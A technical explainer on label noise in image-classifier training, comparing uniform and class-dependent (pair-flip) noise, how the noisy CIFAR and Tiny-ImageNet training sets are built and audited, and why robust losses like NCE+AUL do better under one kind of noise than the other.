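# Uniform and class-dependent label noise as tests of training methods: why a loss can pass one and fail the other

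## What label noise is and what a noise test measures

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning system, such as pictures tagged with the wrong class name. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) attributes these mistakes to human error, faulty measurement, labellers' biases, crowdsourcing and automatic collection from the web. Checking a large dataset by hand is expensive, so researchers look for training methods that produce accurate classifiers even from partly wrong labels. To compare methods, they usually take a clean dataset, deliberately change some of its labels, train on the result, and measure accuracy on test images with unchanged labels.

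Most noise tests corrupt labels in one of two ways. Uniform noise spreads each class's wrong labels evenly over all the other classes, while class-dependent noise sends them to one or a few particular classes. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Hu and Ma (2026) show this in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a range of loss functions (formulas that score how wrong a prediction is). One of these, NCE+AUL, adds a normalised version of the ordinary cross-entropy loss to the asymmetric unhinged loss. With 40% uniform noise, NCE+AUL reached 56.7% test accuracy, compared with 40.0% for cross-entropy. With 40% class-dependent noise, NCE+AUL reached 38.8%, compared with 41.8% for cross-entropy. These are averages over three runs, and the standard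 deviations in the second comparison are 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the three-point deficit is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, found the same reversal with a different loss, α-MAE. It beat cross-entropy by 65.9% to 47.8% under 40% uniform noise and lost by 42.0% to 45.5% under 40% class-dependent noise. In both papers, an advantage of 17 or 18 points became a deficit of about three, although the share of wrong labels was the same. Cross-entropy's score under uniform noise differs by nearly eight points between the papers, despite the same nominal noise rate and type of network, so a loss's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the cross-entropy score from the same experiment.

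### Classifiers, losses and training

A neural-network classifier turns an image into one score per class. The softmax function converts the K scores z(1), …, z(K) into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The loss function then compares these probabilities with the label y. Cross-entropy (CE), the standard choice, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the label:

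CE = −log p(y)

Mean absolute error (MAE) falls in a straight line as that probability rises:

MAE = 1 − p(y)

Ghosh and colleagues write MAE as 2 − 2p(y), which is the same thing doubled.

Suppose there are four classes (cat, dog, car and truck) and a picture of a cat gets the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If the label is "cat", CE is 0.49 and MAE is 0.39. If the label is wrongly "truck", CE is 2.49 and MAE is 0.92. Both losses penalise the network for classifying a mislabelled picture correctly, but CE penalises it far more. As p(y) approaches zero, CE grows without limit, while MAE never exceeds 1.

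Training uses gradient descent, an algorithm that calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It usually does this for a small batch of images at a time, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. The algorithm does not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, so the mislabelled cat moves the weights towards predicting "truck" just as the correctly labelled cats move them towards predicting "cat".

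### Memorisation

Large networks can fit labels that have no relation to the images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, with random ones. Their network still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, but it scored 9.8% on test images, about what guessing would give. Memorisation means fitting individual wrong labels like these, which follow no pattern that could carry over to new images.

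*Reason to Rote* (2025) gives a small example from arithmetic. It trained language models on addition problems, a few of which had false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Partway through training, the models gave the correct sum, 5485, although the training data never paired that answer with that problem. They switched to 7143 only later. By the end, they reproduced the false answers almost perfectly and still added correctly on new problems.

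Memorising wrong labels tends to harm image classifiers more. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network with CE for 200 epochs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, under uniform noise. They averaged ten runs at each noise rate.

| Wrong labels in training set | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels memorised by the end |
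|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |

In the noisy runs, accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. At epoch 5, with 40% of labels wrong, the network still predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images. By about epoch 20 it had memorised half of the wrong labels, and test accuracy fell as it memorised them. Most of the accuracy loss in the table therefore comes from late training, so a method that only slows memorisation can score very well under uniform noise.

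Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, attribute the order of learning to the content of the data and find that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. This holds for common training set-ups, but not always. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite order when every update uses the whole training set. Wrong labels can then influence the update more per example than correct ones, and the networks fitted them first, both in modular arithmetic and on MNIST.

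### Noise rates and transition matrices

The noise rate, written η, is the probability that the corruption replaces a label with a wrong one. A transition matrix also gives the probability of each particular wrong label. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an image of class i carries label j. Each row sums to one, and the diagonal entry is the probability of a correct label for that class.

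Under uniform noise every wrong class is equally likely, so each off-diagonal entry is η/(K − 1). With four classes and a noise rate of 30%, that makes 0.1:

| True class | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Under class-dependent noise the chance and direction of an error depend on the true class. In general the rows may have different noise rates and may split their errors among several classes. The simplest version is the pair flip, in which all the wrong labels of a class go to one fixed other class. Here cats and dogs trade labels, and so do cars and trucks, again at 30%:

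| True class | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The diagonals are identical, so both kinds of noise corrupt the same share of labels. They differ in how often the most common wrong label appears, and the difference grows with the number of classes. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images. At a noise rate of 40%, about 200 of them get a wrong label. Uniform noise spreads those 200 over the 99 other classes, about two to each, while a pair flip gives them all the same wrong label.

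A network can learn class-dependent noise as if it were a fact about the images. Baygorrea and Gomes also ran a pair flip on MNIST, relabelling some images of each digit as the next digit up. At a 40% rate, after a single epoch, the network predicted the wrong label they carried for 21.0% of the mislabelled images, against 0.8% under uniform noise at the same rate. Hardly any of this was memorisation, since the figure would still have been 19.4% if the network's predictions had been unrelated to which images were mislabelled. The network had begun to label some images of a digit as the next digit, whether or not those images were mislabelled. Slowing memorisation does not prevent this kind of error, which the network learns in the first epoch along with the useful patterns.

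### How the test works

Ghosh and colleagues used what is now the usual design. They trained the same network with CE, MAE and a third loss, first without noise, then at two rates of uniform noise and under class-dependent noise. They added the noise by changing the labels of training examples independently at random, scored every result on a noise-free test set, and averaged six runs.

The test labels have to stay clean because the goal is to predict the true classes. If the test set had the same errors as the training set, a classifier that had learned to label 30% of cats as dogs would get credit for those mistakes. Running several noise rates shows where a method begins to fail, and the run without noise shows how much accuracy the method loses when the labels are correct. Cross-entropy (CE) is the baseline because most people would otherwise use it.

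Ghosh and colleagues found that CE and MAE both reached 78.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without label noise. With 30% uniform noise, CE fell to 56.0% and MAE to 70.1%, and with 60% they fell to 30.8% and 53.3%. Under class-dependent noise, MAE reached 61.4% and CE 49.0%, and MAE was also more accurate than CE under this noise on the other five datasets they tested. So robust losses don't necessarily fail under class-dependent noise. However, the transition matrices were random, so a class's wrong labels may have been spread across several other classes, and none of the datasets had more than 50 classes.

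Researchers corrupt labels artificially because they then know both the true labels and the noise rate. With natural errors, they would have to relabel the data to learn either. The memorisation figures above could not be calculated without knowing which labels are wrong. Randomising labels also leaves every other property of the learning problem unchanged, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a drop in accuracy must come from the labels. However, artificial noise is somewhat less realistic, because neither kind depends on what is in the picture, whereas a human labeller is presumably more likely to mislabel a blurred or unusual one.

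### The datasets

Most label-noise comparisons use a few small image collections. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, so each class has 500 training and 100 test images. Its classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five, such as "large carnivores", which contains bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf. Experimenters can use these groups to choose plausible confusions for class-dependent noise.

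Tiny-ImageNet is larger and harder. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* lists 200 classes, each with 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images of 64 by 64 pixels. According to Olympus' software documentation page *Tiny ImageNet*, the organisers released the test images without labels. Accuracy is therefore measured on the 10,000 validation images.

### Two meanings of "symmetric"

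Many papers call uniform noise "symmetric" and class-dependent noise "asymmetric". These papers often also call loss functions "symmetric" or "asymmetric", but with unrelated meanings.

A loss is symmetric if its values, summed over all possible labels, give the same total whatever the network predicts. MAE is symmetric. In the four-class example, its values for the labels cat, dog, car and truck add up to 3, as they would for any other set of probabilities. CE is not symmetric, because its four values add up to 6.98 in that example but to 5.55 if the network gives every class a probability of one quarter. A loss is asymmetric if, whenever the labels are given non-negative weights with one larger than all the others, the prediction that minimises the weighted sum of the losses is the label with the largest weight. Despite the names, Hu and Ma treat symmetric losses as a special case of asymmetric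 ones. A popular loss called "symmetric cross-entropy" is not a symmetric loss, because one of its two parts is ordinary CE.

The results don't support pairing symmetric losses with symmetric noise and asymmetric losses with asymmetric noise, although a theorem backs the first pairing. MAE, a symmetric loss, beat CE under class-dependent ("asymmetric") noise on all six of Ghosh and colleagues' datasets. NCE+AUL is an asymmetric loss, and asymmetric noise is where it lost.

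## Building the uniform and class-dependent training sets

One short program can build both training sets from the true labels and a transition matrix T. Only T differs between uniform and class-dependent noise.

1. Number the training images in a fixed order and make a second list for the noisy labels.
2. Write out T for the chosen recipe and check that every row adds up to one.
3. Start a random number generator from a recorded seed, and use that generator for nothing else.
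4. For each image, find the row of T for its true class and draw a label with the probabilities in that row.
5. Save each image's number, true label and noisy label, together with the seed, the matrix and the nominal noise rate.
6. Train every method on the saved file.

Drawing new labels at every epoch would make the test different and easier. At a noise rate of 40%, each image would have its true label in about 60% of the epochs, and the network would have no fixed wrong label to memorise.

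The label corruption needs its own random seed so that changing the network's starting weights doesn't also change the labels. Repeated runs on one label file measure only the variation from training. To include the variation from the labels, the experimenter has to build several files with different seeds and train a network with every loss on each file.

The program above flips each label independently, as Ghosh and colleagues did, so the number of wrong labels varies by chance. At a 40% noise rate, the number of wrong labels in a CIFAR-100 class has a standard deviation of 11 around its average of 200. Most classes will have between 178 and 222 wrong labels, or an actual noise rate of about 36% to 44%. Over all 50,000 images, the standard deviation of the noise rate is only 0.2 percentage points.

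Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, fixed the count instead. They kept exactly the intended share of clean images in each class and changed the rest. In pseudocode:

```
for each class i:
    n = round(noise rate × number of images in class i)
    pick n images of class i at random, none of them twice
    for each picked image:
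        draw a wrong class, in proportion to row i of T
        write it into the noisy list
```

Flipping each label independently matches the definition of the noise rate as a probability. Fixing the exact number of flipped labels removes one source of variation, which is useful when classes are as small as those in CIFAR-100.

The file should include the image numbers because labels in the wrong order are useless. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, distributes a version of CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, and its maintainers released a second version to fix mismatches between the labels and images. If someone accidentally shuffled a CIFAR-100 label list, about 99% of the labels would be wrong, whatever the intended noise rate.

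### Uniform noise with and without the true class

Researchers build uniform noise in two ways, which produce different amounts of noise. One way is to pick a share η of the images and give each a label from the K − 1 classes other than its true class. Every picked image then has a wrong label, so the actual noise rate equals the nominal rate η. Ortego and colleagues exclude the true class, as does *CrossSplit* (2022), which presents a method that splits the training data to limit memorisation.

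The other way is to pick a share p of the images and redraw their labels from all K classes. Some images then get their true label back, as *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) notes about its own method. *Sparse Double Descent* (2022) describes a variant that shuffles the labels among the picked images. This also returns some true labels, but it keeps the number of labels in each class the same.

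A redraw from K equally likely classes hits the true one with probability 1/K. The actual noise rate, as Lemire Paquin and colleagues also derive it, is therefore

η = p(K − 1)/K

| Share of labels redrawn (p) | Wrong with 10 classes | Wrong with 100 classes | Wrong with 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| 40% | 36% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| 80% | 72% | 79.2% | 79.6% |
| 90% | 81% | 89.1% | 89.6% |

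The fraction of labels to redraw is the intended noise rate multiplied by K/(K − 1). Making 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong requires redrawing 44.4% of them. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the correction is too small to matter much.

On CIFAR-10 it can matter a great deal. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, tested a method called M-DYR-H with both recipes. It blends pairs of training images and, where an image's loss suggests a wrong label, gives more weight to the network's own prediction. At a nominal 80%, M-DYR-H scored 86.8% when they redrew from all classes and 46.3% when they excluded the true class. The results look less strange in order of the actual share of wrong labels:

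| Recipe | Nominal rate | Labels actually wrong | Accuracy of M-DYR-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class excluded | 60% | 60% | 90.3% |
| Redrawn from all classes | 70% | 63% | 89.6% |
| Redrawn from all classes | 80% | 72% | 86.8% |
| Redrawn from all classes | 85% | 76.5% | 71.6% |
| True class excluded | 80% | 80% | 46.3% |
| Redrawn from all classes | 90% | 81% | 40.8% |

The redraw figures come from the best epoch of each run. Accuracy falls steadily as the actual noise rate rises and doesn't otherwise seem to depend on the recipe. The method breaks down somewhere between 72% and 80% wrong labels, and the two versions of "80% noise" lie on either side of that range. On CIFAR-100, where the two versions' actual noise rates differ by less than one percentage point, M-DYR-H scored 48.2% and 45.5%.

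At a nominal noise rate of 90% on ten classes, whether the classes can be learned at all depends on whether a flipped label can be the true class. If it can't, each of the ten labels, including the true one, has a probability of 10%, so the labels contain no information about the images. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, report 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that nominal rate, but they spread the flipped labels over all ten classes, including the true one. That leaves 19% of labels correct, compared with 9% for each wrong class, which is evidently enough for their method.

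Excluding the true class from the replacement labels makes uniform noise simpler to compare with class-dependent noise, because the usual class-dependent flips always change the label.

### CIFAR-10: flips between similar classes

The usual class-dependent recipe for CIFAR-10 relabels some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes and some deer as horses. It also swaps the labels of some cats and dogs. The other classes keep their labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) traces the recipe to a 2017 paper by Patrini and colleagues. At a nominal noise rate of 40%, the truck row of the transition matrix has 0.6 under "truck" and 0.4 under "automobile", while the ship row has 1 under "ship".

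Papers differ on cats and dogs. Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, swap them, so that some cats become "dog" and some dogs become "cat". Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025), in *Drainage*, relabel only cats. With 5,000 training images per class, a nominal 40% gives these totals:

| Class | Images with a wrong label (swap) | Labels in the file (swap) | Labels in the file (cats only) |
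|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| automobile | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| bird | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| cat | 2,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| deer | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| dog | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| frog | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| horse | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| ship | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| truck | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The "40%" is the noise rate within the affected classes. The swap corrupts five of the ten classes, so 10,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong, or 20%. If dogs keep their labels, only four classes have errors and the share drops to 16%.

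Equal nominal noise rates can be misleading. In Kurucu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, CE scored 58.0% under 40% uniform noise and 75.0% under nominally 40% class-dependent noise, which had half as many wrong labels. Comparing these two scores makes class-dependent noise look much easier, and Arazo and colleagues repeat an earlier suggestion that it is. Under 20% uniform noise, which matches the actual share of wrong labels in the class-dependent run, CE scored 76.2%, so nearly all of the difference disappears. The same correction makes MAE's result under class-dependent noise look worse, because MAE scored 58.1% there and 86.2% under 20% uniform noise.

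The recipe also unbalances the classes. The dataset has equal numbers of automobile and truck pictures, but the file contains more than twice as many "automobile" labels as "truck" labels. Two in seven "automobile" labels are on pictures of trucks, while every "truck" label is correct. The imbalance could favour some methods for reasons unrelated to detecting wrong labels. For example, Arazo and colleagues' training objective includes a term that pushes the network to predict all classes equally often. On a balanced test set, this term could partly offset the surplus of "automobile" labels without identifying any mislabelled trucks.

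Other recipes avoid the imbalance. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) swaps labels in both directions within all four pairs, which keeps the class counts equal and makes 32% of labels wrong at a nominal 40%. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* mentions a 2021 paper by Li and colleagues that relabels images from every class as the next class in the list, which makes the full 40% of labels wrong at the same nominal rate. But in CIFAR-10's order, this labels some birds "cat" and some trucks "airplane", so most of the flips don't resemble mistakes a person would make.

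The swap is easy to program incorrectly. If the program first changes 40% of cats to "dog" and then changes 40% of everything labelled "dog" to "cat", it returns 800 cats to their true label. The file then has 5,800 "cat" labels and 4,200 "dog" labels, and only 24% of cats are mislabelled. The program should always look up the flip from the true label and write the result to the separate list.

### CIFAR-100: a ring within each superclass

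On CIFAR-100, the usual class-dependent recipe affects every class. It arranges the five classes of each superclass in a circle and gives each mislabeled image the label of the next class. For example, mislabeled bears become "leopard", leopards "lion", lions "tiger", tigers "wolf" and wolves "bear". Ortego and colleagues, Kurucu and colleagues, and Taha and colleagues all use this circular flip.

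Since every class is affected, a nominal noise rate of 40% means that 40% of all labels are wrong. Each class loses about 200 labels to the next class and gains about 200 from the one before, so it still has about 500. If exactly 200 labels are flipped in each class, the class size stays at exactly 500. If each label is flipped independently, the class size has a standard deviation of about 15.

Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 at the same nominal noise rate of 40% at least doubles the share of wrong labels, removes the class imbalance and makes the classification problem harder. If a loss does well on one dataset and badly on the other, any of these changes might be the reason.

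Some papers do not use the full ring. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) flips labels between two randomly chosen classes in each superclass. This affects 40 of the 100 classes, so at a nominal 40% only 16% of labels are wrong. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* flips labels at random within the superclass. If the other four classes share the errors equally, each gets about 50 of a class's 200 wrong labels, whereas the ring gives all 200 to one class. Random flipping therefore has the same overall noise rate as the ring but a larger label margin.

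*Relation Modeling and Distillation for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) lists "pairflip" as a third type of noise, which changes labels from each class to a neighbouring class. The circular flip is also a pair flip, but the two differ in which class receives the wrong labels. CIFAR-100 numbers its classes alphabetically, so a flip to the next number turns apples into "aquarium fish". Both versions have 40% wrong labels, balanced classes and one wrong label per class. Running both would show how much a method's result depends on how similar the confused classes are.

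### Random transition matrices

Ghosh and colleagues generated a new random matrix for each experiment. In every row, the diagonal entry was larger than each of the others, so that the true label remained the most common one. They call such a matrix "diagonal dominant". The row 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 meets their condition even though 60% of its labels are wrong. It fails the usual mathematical definition, which is stricter because it compares the diagonal entry with the sum of the others.

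One way to build such a matrix is as follows:

1. Choose a noise rate η(i) for each class i, and put 1 − η(i) on the diagonal.
2. Draw a random positive number for each of the other K − 1 entries in the row.
3. Scale those numbers so that they add up to η(i).
4. Draw the row again if any of them is as large as the diagonal entry.

With few classes, a random matrix produces errors that favour some wrong labels over others. With many classes, it comes close to uniform noise. If the random numbers are evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and the noise rate on CIFAR-100 is 40%, wrong labels have an average probability of 0.4%, and the most common one only about 0.8%. A random matrix on CIFAR-100 is therefore a poor test of how a method handles concentrated errors, unless the experimenter first sets most of the wrong-label entries to zero.

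### Tiny-ImageNet: no standard map

Tiny-ImageNet has no equally standard grouping of its 200 classes, and many papers test it only with uniform noise. These include the papers by Arazo and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, *CrossSplit*, and *AugLoss* (2022), although *AugLoss* uses both kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Dataset Distillers Are Good Label Denoisers In the Wild* (2024) also tests Tiny-ImageNet with class-dependent noise, as does *Meta Transition Adaptation for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), which includes a diagram of the flips in a supplementary file. *Trust-Aware Diversion for Data-Effective Distillation* (2025) tests Tiny-ImageNet at 20% and 40% noise and describes flips to the next class in the same superclass. Tiny-ImageNet doesn't come with superclasses, so applying that rule requires choosing a grouping first.

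The simplest option is to flip labels from each class to the next by number, and from the last class to the first. This gives the full nominal noise rate and balanced classes, and it tests how a method copes when all of a class's errors go to one wrong label. It tests confusion between similar classes only where neighbours in the list happen to be alike. The map should record class names as well as numbers, because a program that sorts the class folders by name may number the classes differently from one that follows the dataset's own class list.

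A more realistic option is to group classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. ImageNet, the parent of Tiny-ImageNet, takes its classes from WordNet. Tabby, Persian cat and Egyptian cat could form one ring. This tests confusion between related concepts, which often look alike, but not always. Some classes may have no close relative. If 20 of the 200 classes kept their labels for that reason, a nominal noise rate of 40% would become 36%.

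Flipping labels to each class's nearest WordNet neighbour, without forming rings, can also unbalance the classes. If two classes have the same nearest neighbour, that neighbour loses 200 of its 500 labels and gains 400, for a total of 700. A class that is not the nearest neighbour of any other class falls to 300. Rings avoid this problem, but some of their pairs are less natural.

In a third approach, Ortego and colleagues based the flips on mistakes that networks make. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and averaged their confusion matrices, which record how often a network mistakes each class for each other class. They then kept 100 randomly chosen classes, rescaled the rows and used them to draw wrong labels. The same procedure should work for Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes. The diagonal has to be set to zero before drawing, or some of the supposedly wrong labels will be correct,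 as in a uniform redraw.

This approach tests visual confusion more directly than WordNet does, but it spreads each class's errors over several other classes, so it is less suited to showing what happens when one wrong label becomes very common. The flips still depend only on the class, not on the picture.

### Checking the files before training

An audit takes a few seconds and catches most of the mistakes described above. It should check the labels after the training program loads them, because the program can match labels from a correct file to the wrong images.

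1. Count how many images of each true class i have each label j. Divide each row by its total to get the actual transition matrix, and compare it with T.
2. Divide the number of wrong labels by the number of images to get the overall error share.
3. Count the labels in each class. The expected count for label j is the sum, over all true classes i, of the number of images in class i times T(i, j).
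4. Look at a few dozen images with their true labels, to check the order.
5. Confirm that the test labels haven't changed.

At a nominal 40%, the overall error share and the class counts should come out as follows:

| Recipe | Wrong labels overall | Labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, true class excluded | 40% | about equal |
| Uniform, redrawn from all classes, CIFAR-10 | 36% | about 5,000 |
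| CIFAR-10 flips, cats and dogs swap | 20% | 3,000, 5,000 or 7,000 |
| CIFAR-10 flips, only cats become "dog" | 16% | 3,000, 5,000 or 7,000 |
| CIFAR-10, all four pairs swap | 32% | about 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ring within each superclass | 40% | about 500 |
| CIFAR-100, two classes swap per superclass | 16% | about 500 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ring over all classes | 40% | about 500 |

If each label is flipped independently, the results will differ slightly from these figures. On a CIFAR dataset with 40% uniform noise, an overall share of wrong labels between 39.6% and 40.4% is normal. A share of 36% on CIFAR-10 almost certainly means that the program drew the new labels from all classes, including the correct one. Single entries of the matrix vary much more. Under uniform noise on CIFAR-100, each wrong label gets about two images from a given class on average, but the most common one will typically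 get about six by chance. A count near 200 in one entry would mean that the program had loaded the class-dependent file by mistake.

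## Choosing noise rates for the two tests

Uniform noise at 40% and a pair flip at 40% corrupt the same number of labels, but the pair flip is harder because it concentrates each class's errors on one wrong label.

The label margin and the label ratio measure the difference. The margin is the true label's share of the labels on a class's images minus the share of the most common wrong label. The ratio is the first share divided by the second. On CIFAR-100, 40% uniform noise gives a margin of 0.596 and a ratio of 148.5, while a 40% pair flip gives 0.2 and 1.5.

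### Deriving the margin and its limits

Suppose a class has noise rate η and its wrong labels fall evenly on m other classes. The true label has a share of 1 − η and each of those wrong labels has a share of η/m, so:

margin = 1 − η − η/m

ratio = m(1 − η)/η

Uniform noise uses every wrong class, so m = K − 1:

margin = 1 − η − η/(K − 1) = 1 − ηK/(K − 1)

A pair flip uses one wrong class, so m = 1:

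margin = 1 − 2η

The margin reaches zero when η = m/(m + 1). For uniform noise this limit is (K − 1)/K, or 90% with 10 classes, 99% with 100 and 99.5% with 200. For a pair flip it is 50%, regardless of the number of classes. Ghosh and colleagues prove their robustness theorems only for noise rates below these limits. Random flips within a CIFAR-100 superclass have an intermediate limit of 80%, because there are four possible wrong labels.

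At the uniform limit, the labels contain no information about the images. A pair flip above 50% fails because no training method could tell from the file alone which class names are right. If 60% of bears are labelled "leopard", 60% of leopards are labelled "lion", and so on round the ring, the file is identical to one with the class names moved one place and a 40% pair flip in the opposite direction.

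This is why papers commonly test uniform noise up to 80% but class-dependent noise only up to 40% or 45%. On 100 classes, 80% uniform noise leaves a margin of 0.192. A pair flip leaves a margin of 0.2 at 40% and 0.1 at 45%, but at 80% the margin would be −0.6.

The limits assume that every picture clearly belongs to one class. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* and point out that noise can change the most likely label of an ambiguous picture at a lower rate. Suppose a blurred animal is a bear with probability 0.7 and a leopard with probability 0.3. After a 40% flip round the ring, its label is "bear" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and "leopard" with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. At this rate, the most likely label changes for any bear-or-leopard picture whose probability of being a bear is between 50%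 and 75%. Uniform noise shrinks the lead of "bear" but doesn't reverse it below the 99% limit. A 40% pair flip is therefore already a severe test on a dataset with many similar classes.

### Margins and ratios at the usual rates

| Noise | Margin, 10 classes | Ratio, 10 classes | Margin, 100 classes | Ratio, 100 classes | Margin, 200 classes | Ratio, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 20% | 0.778 | 36 | 0.798 | 396 | 0.799 | 796 |
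| Uniform 40% | 0.556 | 13.5 | 0.596 | 148.5 | 0.598 | 298.5 |
| Uniform 60% | 0.333 | 6 | 0.394 | 66 | 0.397 | 132.7 |
| Uniform 80% | 0.111 | 2.25 | 0.192 | 24.75 | 0.196 | 49.75 |
| Pair flip 10% | 0.8 | 9 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Pair flip 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Pair flip 30% | 0.4 | 2.33 | 0.4 | 2.33 | 0.4 | 2.33 |
| Pair flip 40% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Pair flip 45% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.1 | 1.22 |

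No uniform noise rate matches a 40% pair flip on 100 classes in both margin and ratio. The margins are about equal when uniform noise is 80% (exactly equal at 79.2%), but the pair flip is much harsher by ratio. Its ratio is 1.5, while that of 80% uniform noise is 24.75. Uniform noise would have to reach 98.5% to lower its ratio to 1.5, and only seven or eight of a class's 500 labels would then be correct.

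The ratios for uniform noise use expected counts. In an actual CIFAR-100 file with 80% uniform noise, each class has about 100 correct labels, and its most common wrong label typically appears about ten times by chance. The ratio is then nearer 10 than 25, which is still much milder noise than a ratio of 1.5.

### Which test is harder depends on memorisation

Imagine a classifier that labels a picture of a bear by a vote. It finds the n most similar training pictures, all of them really bears, and takes their most common label, breaking ties at random. With 100 classes, it would make the following share of errors:

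| Pictures in the vote | Uniform 40% | Uniform 80% | Pair flip 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 8% | 66% | 32% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 9% | 15% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% |

A vote of one resembles memorisation, because a single wrong label causes an error. Only the share of wrong labels matters in this case, so 40% uniform noise and a 40% pair flip are equally hard. In larger votes, uniform noise does less damage than a pair flip because the wrong votes are split among 99 classes. In a vote of 25 pictures, even 80% uniform noise causes fewer errors than a 40% pair flip.

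Feng and colleagues prove a result close to the one-picture case for neural networks. They analyse a network trained with CE until it fits every noisy label, and assume for simplicity that the training set contains every possible input exactly once. The network's accuracy is then roughly the share of correct labels, with a small reduction for ambiguous inputs, and does not depend on the margin.

A real network also makes mistakes without label noise, so a rough prediction for CE is its accuracy on clean labels multiplied by the share of correct labels. Hu and Ma's CIFAR-100 results allow a check, starting from CE's 71.4% without noise:

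| Noise | Share of correct labels | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy of CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 20% | 80% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Uniform 40% | 60% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Uniform 60% | 40% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| Uniform 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| Class-dependent 10% | 90% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| Class-dependent 20% | 80% | 57.2% | 58.4% |
| Class-dependent 30% | 70% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Class-dependent 40% | 60% | 42.9% | 41.8% |

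The prediction is good except under heavy uniform noise, where CE does worse than predicted. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, it is within two points of CE's accuracy at all six noise settings. So for CE trained to the end, the two tests are about equally hard when they have the same share of wrong labels. Equal margins don't make them equally hard, since CE scored 7.8% under 80% uniform noise and 41.8% under 40% class-dependent noise.

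NCE+AUL shows the opposite pattern at moderate noise rates, where its accuracy follows the margin more closely than the share of wrong labels. It scored 56.7% under 40% uniform noise and 57.9% under 20% class-dependent noise, which have nearly the same margin. Under 40% class-dependent noise, which has the same share of wrong labels as the uniform test, it fell to 38.8%. This pattern breaks down under heavy noise. NCE+AUL reached only 13.1% under 80% uniform noise, although the margin is nearly the same as under 40% class-dependent noise.

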